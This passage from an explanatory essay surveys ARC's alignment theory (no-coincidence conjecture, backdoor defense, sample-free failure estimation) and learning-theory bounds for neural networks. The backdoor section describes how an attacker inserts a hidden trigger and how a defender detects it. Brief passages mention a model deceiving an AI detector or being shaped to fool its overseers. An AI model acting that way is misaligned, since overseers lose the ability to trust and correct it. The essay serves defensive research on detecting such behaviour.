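But this is a worst-case result. The reduction uses networks that encode difficult formulas, and nobody has shown that training produces networks like them. Training might leave regularities that make a network easier to check, or it might produce networks that are just as hard. ARC's researchers have therefore studied easier versions of the problem, in which the checker gets a hint about how the network works, judges only one input, or estimates an average.

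### Coincidences and their reasons

Mathematicians are confident that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains this confidence by the principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the decimals, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

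The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit sends bits along wires through a series of gates. Each gate computes a one-to-one function, so the circuit's output always determines its input. For a circuit C with 3n wires, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

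For n = 10, about a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If C scrambled its inputs like a random permutation, each of these would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, and on average 1,024 of them would do so. The probability that none does is

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

or about 10^−445 for n = 10.

Some circuits still have the property. A circuit that flips every bit has it, because the final zeros become ones, and flipping just one of the last ten wires is enough. In the post's model, a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate computes a random one of the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. Only one in 35 of these functions always keeps or always flips a given wire's bit. With 100 layers, the probability that at least one of the last ten wires passes through only such gates and is flipped an odd number of times is about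 2 × 10^−154, which is about 10^291 times the probability of getting the property by luck.

So a circuit with the property is far more likely to have it for a reason like this than by chance. The reason is also short ("wire 23 always flips"), and anyone can check it by looking at 100 gates.

The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

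- whenever P(C) is true, some π of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V can accept circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2^n cases now matter, and each violates the property with probability 2^−n, so P(C) holds with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept every circuit that has the property, and a circuit of this kind may have no other structure for the advice to describe. V therefore has to accept based on the untouched wires alone and will be wrong about most circuits like this, so the advice is closer to a plausible argument than to a proof.

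ARC first considered circuits with one output bit that is always 1, but a verifier could test that by trying a few random inputs. In the final version, with n = 100, only about one in 10^30 of the relevant inputs violates P in a random circuit, so random tests would find no violation whether or not P holds.

### What a proof or a refutation would imply

Deciding whether P(C) is true is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Take any formula F with n variables and build a circuit on three blocks of n wires, x, y and z. The circuit never changes x or y. It keeps z if x satisfies F, and it flips every bit of z if x doesn't. Running it twice restores the input, so it is reversible. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros only if x satisfies F, so the property holds exactly when F is unsatisfiable. (The post's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip.)

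For the formula at the start of this section, the input with p and r true, q false and z = 000 comes out unchanged, so the property fails. Adding (not p or q) and (p or not q) makes the formula unsatisfiable, and then every input that ends in 000 produces an output that ends in 111.

If the conjecture required V to reject 100 per cent of the circuits that lack the property, rather than 99 per cent, it would imply that NP equals coNP, because V's advice strings would then be short certificates of unsatisfiability. As it stands, V may be wrong about every circuit that encodes a formula, provided that these are rare among random circuits.

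Refuting the conjecture would prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, because a verifier that makes no mistakes exists if NP equals coNP. The Alignment Research Center expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, since a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

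The estimate e^(−2^n) depends on the conjecture that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. *More Efficient Approximate k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) proves a weaker result: with roughly nk log(1/ε) random gates, the joint distribution of the outputs for any k inputs is within ε of the distribution under a random permutation.

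Even k = 2 is useful if ε is small enough. For n = 10, the number of inputs that violate P then has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 32, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most about one circuit in 1,000 has no such inputs. This bound is much weaker than 10^−445, but it is relevant to the wording of the conjecture, which could refer to 99 per cent of all random circuits or to 99 per cent of those that lack the property. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, points out that the two versions are equivalent if the share of circuits with the property tends to zero.

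*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, one can raise the 99 per cent as close to 100 as one likes. Deciding whether V wrongly accepts a circuit is in NP, so the circuit can be translated into a new one that lacks the property exactly when V wrongly accepts the original. A stricter verifier accepts the original only if V accepts both circuits. It still accepts every circuit that has the property, and the extra assumption is that it rejects at least some fixed share of the circuits V wrongly accepts.

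If each round catches a tenth of the remaining mistakes, 88 rounds reduce them from 1 per cent to one in a million. But if the translation takes quadratic time, each round doubles the exponent in the bound on running time, and 88 rounds multiply that exponent by about 3 × 10^26. Hilton replied that he didn't see why the assumption should hold. The post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false.

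Aaronson describes a version for neural networks, which he credits to Christiano. The network receives 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and an input is bad if all n outputs are negative. With random weights, each input is bad with probability about 2^−n, so a network with n = 10 would again have about 1,024 bad inputs on average. The conjecture is that if a network has no bad inputs, some short advice would let a checker distinguish it, with about 99 per cent confidence, from a network with random weights.

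Aaronson suspects that when a network has no bad inputs, the usual reason may be too inscrutable for any short advice to capture. He thinks that settling this question either way would tell us something new about the prospects for understanding networks from their weights.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hasn't worked on it directly for some time, but *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes it as partly supporting the group's whole agenda. If the conjecture were false, ARC might give up the belief that networks are explainable. ARC intends the explanations for algorithms to use, and people might not understand them at all. A proof of the conjecture would leave open how to find the advice, because the conjecture only claims that the advice exists.

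### Defending against a hidden trigger

Checking one suspicious input is a smaller task than certifying a whole network. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the first task as a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger.

An attacker picks a rule f from some class and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker picks a second rule f* from the class, which must disagree with f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. With probability one half, the defender receives f and another random input. Otherwise she receives f* and the trigger. She can inspect the rule she receives and see random examples of its answers, and she must say which case she is in.

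The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, he could choose a rule that already had an odd exception at the trigger and then remove it, and the defender might have no way to tell the original rule from the altered one.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that she can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)),

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ hides a constant factor. She can always get one half by guessing.

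To do better, she tries to work out what the original rule would have answered. From about m = 1/(5ε) examples, a known method predicts the answer for a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension. If the prediction differs from the answer of the rule she was given, she counts that as a vote for "altered". She repeats this with fresh examples and follows the majority.

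When the rule is altered, a vote can be wrong because its examples include an input on which f and f* disagree. This happens to at most one vote in five on average, so with thousands of votes it almost never affects a quarter of them. A vote can also be wrong even when every example agrees with the original rule. Adding votes may not reduce this second kind of error, since all the votes concern the same input. But its average rate is d/m, so the probability that it affects a quarter or more of the votes is at most 4d/m. When the rule is unaltered, the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m. Averaged over the two cases, her probability of losing is at most about 3d/m, or 15dε.

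For rectangles, with d = 4, and a change that affects one input in 100,000, each vote uses about 20,000 examples and she loses at most about 0.06 per cent of the time. For a class of VC dimension one million, keeping this bound below 1 per cent requires ε below about 7 × 10^−10. The guarantee is therefore strongest against changes that affect the fewest inputs. A rule with such a rare exception is unusual in its class, and relearning it from a modest number of examples tends to remove the exception.

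The VC dimension also explains when defence must fail. Suppose d inputs are equally likely and the class can label them in every possible way. Changing the label of one input gives another rule in the class, affects only 1/d of the distribution and cannot be detected from the other labels.

The prediction method takes exponential time, but an efficient PAC learner can replace it when one exists, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least if programs may consult a shared source of random answers. The counterexample is a class of 2^n random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. An attacker cannot swap one for another that differs on only a few inputs, so defence is trivial, but no efficient learner can find the right function. Christiano and colleagues, who give this example, conjecture that a similar class exists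 without the shared source if one-way functions exist.

Decision trees are a more natural example where defence is easier than learning. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can run the tree once on the suspicious input and flag that input if the leaf is unusually deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε = 2^−60, and the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the altered one. The trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits they read on the trigger. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. This fraction can be at most ε, so a + b is at least 60. The chance that a random trigger reaches depth 30 or more in the original tree is at most 1,000/2^30, about one in a million. If it doesn't, b is above 30, and the defender notices.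 Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every circuit of polynomial size. It is still unknown whether one exists for Boolean formulas, which Kearns and Valiant showed to be hard to learn.

The game is also easier for the defender than some real situations, because the trigger is chosen at random and an unaltered rule exists for comparison. A model that learned a dangerous behavior during training may never have had a clean version.

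### Estimates that need no samples

A developer may settle for knowing how often a network fails. The usual method is to run it on random inputs, but very rare failures take too many runs to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. It would take about 10^18 runs to see one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

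The matching sampling principle generalises this. Let a network with weights θ take a context c and an input x, and let M(c, x) be its output. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G and that, for any weights, there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves. Given θ, π, c and a tolerance ε, G estimates the average output over all x. It takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error satisfies

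average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The context c prevents a trivial solution in which the explanation just states the answer, because c is random and works like a question nobody knew in advance. The explanation has to help with most such questions.

G must also be "mechanistic", a condition that ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it means that G must not extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose G estimates from the known structure of a network with n-bit inputs that the average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Its new estimate should be 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give an estimate of 1. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be an explanation that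 G could use.

For example, suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The reason for the difference might be that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 502 of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and G can try all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it does slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle requires G only to match sampling in general, although ARC hopes for much better results on highly structured networks.

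In another version, an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of computation proportional to that of training. Developers would need something like this in practice, because they can use an explanation only if someone can find it.

### Where the estimates work

ARC's clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study how to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

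The method works out how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. For example, if the squares of a first-layer unit's weights add up to 2, its total input is normal with variance 2, and its average output after ReLU is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.564. An estimate of that average from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.008.

In later layers the totals are only approximately normal. The method describes them by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances. Higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

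To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε² when ε is at most about 1/n. The proof requires polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a very large width. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

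The new method does especially well on rare events. With a budget of 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. With the same amount of computation, the new method had a relative error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that. Wu and colleagues also used it to train a small network to imitate another, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights.

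They contrast their approach with most of the theory of wide random networks, which fixes the input and averages over the weights. They also cite a 2025 paper by Dunbar and Aaronson, which uses wide networks as a baseline for the no-coincidence conjecture and studies how covariances decay with depth.

*Competing with sampling* also reports methods that match sampling on three simpler random problems: estimating the volume where random half-spaces overlap, the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s.

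### What is still missing

In all these cases the explanation is empty, because random weights have no structure that needs explaining, so the real test is trained networks. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. Dropping the higher cumulants doesn't work for these networks, because training can make them the largest. An explanation can list the quantities needed to calculate them, but ARC was still looking for a fast way to sum the resulting series.

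The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which structure matters, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. The structure of a finished network might also be impossible to find efficiently, so ARC plans to record new structure as it appears during training. Even for networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues don't know whether one can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the estimate has to be very precise.

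Real data add another difficulty, because some facts about the world have to be measured. Analyzing a chatbot's weights can't determine, for example, how often people will ask it for homework help. ARC accepts sampling for such facts because nothing has shaped the world to fool a model's overseers, as training may have shaped the model. ARC has spent little time on methods that combine sampling the world with analyzing the weights.

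Someone also has to specify what counts as a catastrophe. ARC imagines a detector built from other AI systems, but a model smarter than the detector could learn to deceive it. A related hope is to flag cases where a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons. Nobody has managed to state this as a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano distinguishes two assumptions behind the programme. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and efficient checking depends on this second assumption. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

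## How far does the theory apply to neural networks as they are trained?

ARC tries to explain what a trained network does, while learning theorists are still trying to explain why trained networks work on new data. A typical network has more adjustable weights than training examples, and bounds based on VC dimension are useless for a class of rules that large.

### Networks that fit random labels

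Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The random labels have no relation to the photographs, so no network's expected accuracy on new labels can exceed 10 per cent.

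| Network | Weights | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the real ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

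These runs used no explicit regularization (measures meant to prevent overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights). Adding these measures raised the Inception network's test accuracy on real labels from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so they help, but the network achieves most of its accuracy without them.

A VC bound holds for every distribution, so it has to cover the random labels. With those labels, the network classifies every training image correctly but gets about 90 per cent of new images wrong, so the bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error. The same bound therefore allows an error of about 90 per cent on the real labels, where the actual error is 14 per cent.

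Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR10 that is 103,072 weights. The first d weights turn each image into a different number. The n hidden units have thresholds between successive numbers, so the first unit responds to every image, the second to all but the image with the lowest number, and so on. The n output weights can then be set in order, each fitting the label of one more image without changing the outputs for the earlier ones.

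None of this contradicts the classical theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that those theorems give the conditions under which a learner has a guarantee for every distribution, and that a learner without one can still do well on particular distributions. But the theorems no longer explain why the networks succeed. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, a network that fits them all has no training error but is wrong about at least 10 per cent of new labels. Such networks often predict well even though the gap between their training error and their error on new labels never falls below 10 points, however much data there is.

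### Bounds that count bits

Another kind of bound depends on which rule the training finds. Before seeing any data, one gives every rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the union bound, each rule then gets that share of the permitted failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error − training error ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)].

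Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues count this bound among the simplest generalization bounds in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). A common choice of prior is P(h) = 2^−C for a rule h that compresses to C bits.

With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.001, the small Inception network, at about 53 million bits, has a useless bound of about 1,900 percentage points. If someone could compress it to 1,000 bytes, the bound would be 24 points. The network that memorized random labels almost certainly can't be compressed that far, because 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits and anyone with the images could recover the labels from the network. Its bound is therefore about 107 points or more. Unlike a VC bound, this one can differ between the two networks.

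PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to learners that output a probability distribution over many rules. The penalty grows as the learner's final distribution moves further from the prior. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this method to get a non-vacuous bound (one better than a trivial guarantee) for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), their bound covers a randomized network, not an ordinary one with fixed weights.

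Bounds are harder to prove for language models because successive tokens (words or pieces of words) aren't independent. The first bounds therefore counted whole documents as examples, and they required such extreme compression that the resulting models wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted individual tokens instead and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B (70 billion weights). But the LLaMA2 bound applies to a version with its weights rounded to 2 bits, not to the original.

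Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight. The training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the bound on the loss is about 1.8 nats higher, or 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45. Random guessing means choosing among 50,000, so the bound is much better than chance. It covers new tokens in the contexts that appeared in training, but not whole new texts.

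A non-vacuous bound can still guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. A loss equal to the bound is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens.

The tightest recent results concern fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a 4-billion-weight model trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. They treat the base model as part of the prior, so only the change made by fine-tuning needs a short description. A teacher model is first trained with no limit on the size of its change. A student then learns to imitate the teacher using very few adjustable numbers, each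 rounded to one of five values. Only the student's final change counts toward the bound's complexity term, regardless of how much computation was used to find it.

In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the base model's and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy. With about 450,000 mathematics questions, the penalty for the size of the change was 7 to 8 per cent, which corresponds to a change of about a kilobyte.

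The guarantee doesn't cover the teacher. It also fails if the tasks in use come from a different distribution, unless the developer has labeled examples from that distribution. The theorem requires a base model fixed independently of the questions, so it wouldn't strictly apply if the base model's earlier training included some of them.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that such bounds place neural networks well within the existing theory. A learner can keep an enormous class of rules as long as it prefers some to others, a preference the paper calls a soft inductive bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations based on the idea that training tends to produce simple networks. They argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class, whereas the simplicity of a single network depends on the language used to describe it.

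The weighted bound above holds for any language chosen in advance, even one in which only bizarre rules have short descriptions. It is tight when the language happens to suit the data, but it doesn't explain why ordinary data suit the inductive biases of neural networks.

### When uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give a reason to doubt that a bound for a compressed network can always be extended to the original network. They first tested bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. For networks trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, the test error fell as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew as m^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data makes the error 3.3 times smaller and the bound 6.6 times larger.

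They then constructed cases in which every bound based on uniform convergence must fail. In the simplest, a few coordinates of each input carry the signal and D others are random noise. The learner adds up its training inputs, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1), so its weights contain the signal and a trace of every example's noise.

On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the right answer, and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(m/D). With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, this typical size is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about one new input in 26,000. On a training input, the noise matches the trace it left in the classifier during training, and this adds about 32 more towards the right answer. If we reverse the sign of that input's noise, it subtracts about 32 instead, so the total is about −28 and the classifier gets the example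 wrong.

The reversed training set is as typical a sample as the original, because noise and reversed noise are equally likely. A uniform convergence bound must therefore cover the gap between the classifier's error on the reversed set, which is 100 per cent, and its true error, which is nearly zero. This makes the bound close to 100 per cent, even if the class contains only the accurate classifiers that this algorithm produces.

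Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a real training run. A network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, where the spheres had radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error was small, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

The argument covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as those from nearly all existing techniques do. It doesn't rule out good bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves an accurate classifier with a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression may have a similar effect on real networks. A developer who wants the guarantee might therefore have to deploy the compressed network, even if it performs worse.

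### Singular learning theory

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded, studies how this redundancy affects Bayesian learning. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with a mathematician who works in the field, presents the theory as broad enough to include deep networks.

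The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. Near the best weights, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With two weights a and b and a loss of a² + b², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If b has no effect and the loss is a², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. In a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of weights, and redundancy makes it smaller.

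The free energy F of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its probability after n examples, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. Watanabe's formula, without its smaller terms, is

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose one region has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and another has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. After 1,000 examples their free energies are about 169 and 435, so the learner strongly favours the first region, which fits less well but has more redundancy. After 100,000 examples they are about 10,115 and 9,576, and it favours the second. The switch comes at about 42,600 examples and takes only about a thousand more or fewer. Researchers hope that this mechanism can explain sudden changes during the training of real networks.

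Joar Skalse doubts that the theory explains why networks generalize. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that a low λ doesn't imply a simple function, because λ depends on how the weights encode functions. Skalse's example is a polynomial learner with 15 parameters, but a learner with one parameter u, f(x) = (1 − u⁴)x², is enough to show this. Setting u = 0 gives x², and u = 1 or −1 gives the simpler function 0. For the coefficient of x² to be within 0.0001 of its correct value, u has to be within 0.1 of 0 for the first function but within about 0.000025 of 1 or −1 for the second. The theory therefore predicts a preference for x² when both functions fit the data.

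Skalse also objects that the main theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains generalization. Skalse's alternative explanation is that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, and that training resembles picking at random among the weights that fit the data.

Murfet's reply separates two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, and he thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, and he agrees that current results are "far from resolving" it. He defends the theory as a useful reduction of the problem. For a learner that picks weights at random from its Bayesian posterior, the expected loss on new data is about

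L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν measures how much the loss fluctuates among plausible weights. One can then ask why all three quantities are small for networks on natural data. Skalse accepted this account of the disagreement but still expects more from studying how weights map to functions. Both think the theory may help to explain sudden changes in training.

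Filan (2024), in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, discusses a refined coefficient that researchers used to find a new circuit (a group of parts that work together) in language models. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes a programme that relates training data to structures inside a model, with uses in interpretability and alignment. These uses need an informative measurement more than a complete explanation of generalization. But *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data, the theory's approximations may be wrong by an amount exponential in the number of parameters.

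### What gradient descent fails to find

Other theorems predict that networks will fail to learn certain rules. A standard test is parity, which Gaussian elimination learns easily from clean labels. With a squared-error loss and labels of 1 and −1, the labels affect each weight's average gradient only through their correlation with some function g of the input. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of g's correlations with all 2^n parities of n input bits sum to at most the average of g².

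For 100 bits, a typical parity therefore changes the gradient by at most about 2^−50 of g's size, and a batch would need about 2^100 examples to distinguish this change from random variation. For 30 bits, a batch would need about a billion. If the parity is known to use only three of 100 bits, there are 161,700 candidates, and batches of roughly that size might be enough.

Experiments agree with this picture. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks that learned parities on short inputs but did no better than guessing when the inputs reached around 30 bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that several kinds of network learned parities that depend on only k of n bits in about n^O(k) steps, close to the theoretical limit for statistical queries. The weights improved all along,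 but the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so the drop could not have been predicted from the error alone.

These failures concern one training method, not every efficient algorithm. The successes of deep learning don't refute the hardness theorems, which state only that every efficient algorithm fails on some rules in a class. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy says that it can be infeasible for one network to learn what another computes, yet networks often succeed on real problems. She infers that the real world has some property that makes it learnable, but nobody can yet describe the class of rules that networks learn. Without such a description, we can't use a worst-case theorem to predict whether a network will learn a particular new task.

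### Is the theory worth the effort?

Kosoy argues that theory is needed for situations unlike the training data. She tells Petillo that defending against dangerous AI would take systems that plan and model the world better than people do, which is "far outside the training distribution" of a model that imitates people. Nobody knows whether such a model would keep its good behaviour there, so she wants provable models like those of cryptography. Hoogland compares AI with the steam engine, which people built before they had the science to prevent its disasters.

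Critics reply that the theory's assumptions don't match real systems. Skalse calls the significance of singular learning theory "somewhat over-hyped", partly because it relies on infinite data. Another researcher, replying to Skalse's post, wants the field to be "more guided by empiricism and experiments" because theories of learning tend to oversimplify even very small networks. Kosoy concedes part of this. Her programme doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody understands it mathematically, though she hopes to include it later. She also wants a theory general enough to cover people and whatever algorithms replace today's.

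The classical bounds are also "very worst-case and therefore loose", as Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, and designers of learning algorithms don't use them directly. Zhu and colleagues show that a bound can be fairly tight for a small change to a large model, but their bound assumes that new tasks resemble the training tasks, an assumption Kosoy expects to fail. Her argument therefore supports looking for new theorems more than relying on the existing ones.

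The disagreement about time is harder to settle with mathematics. According to Kosoy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once funded her work and spent years on foundational theory, turned to public outreach and policy because it believes too little time is left to develop the theory. In the interview she estimated that AI capable of threatening human survival was still several decades away. She added that if policy delays dangerous AI, "it's only buying us time", and that theory is the best use of that time. This is a good reply if the delay happens, but if it doesn't and her estimate is much too long, the theory may not be ready when people need it.
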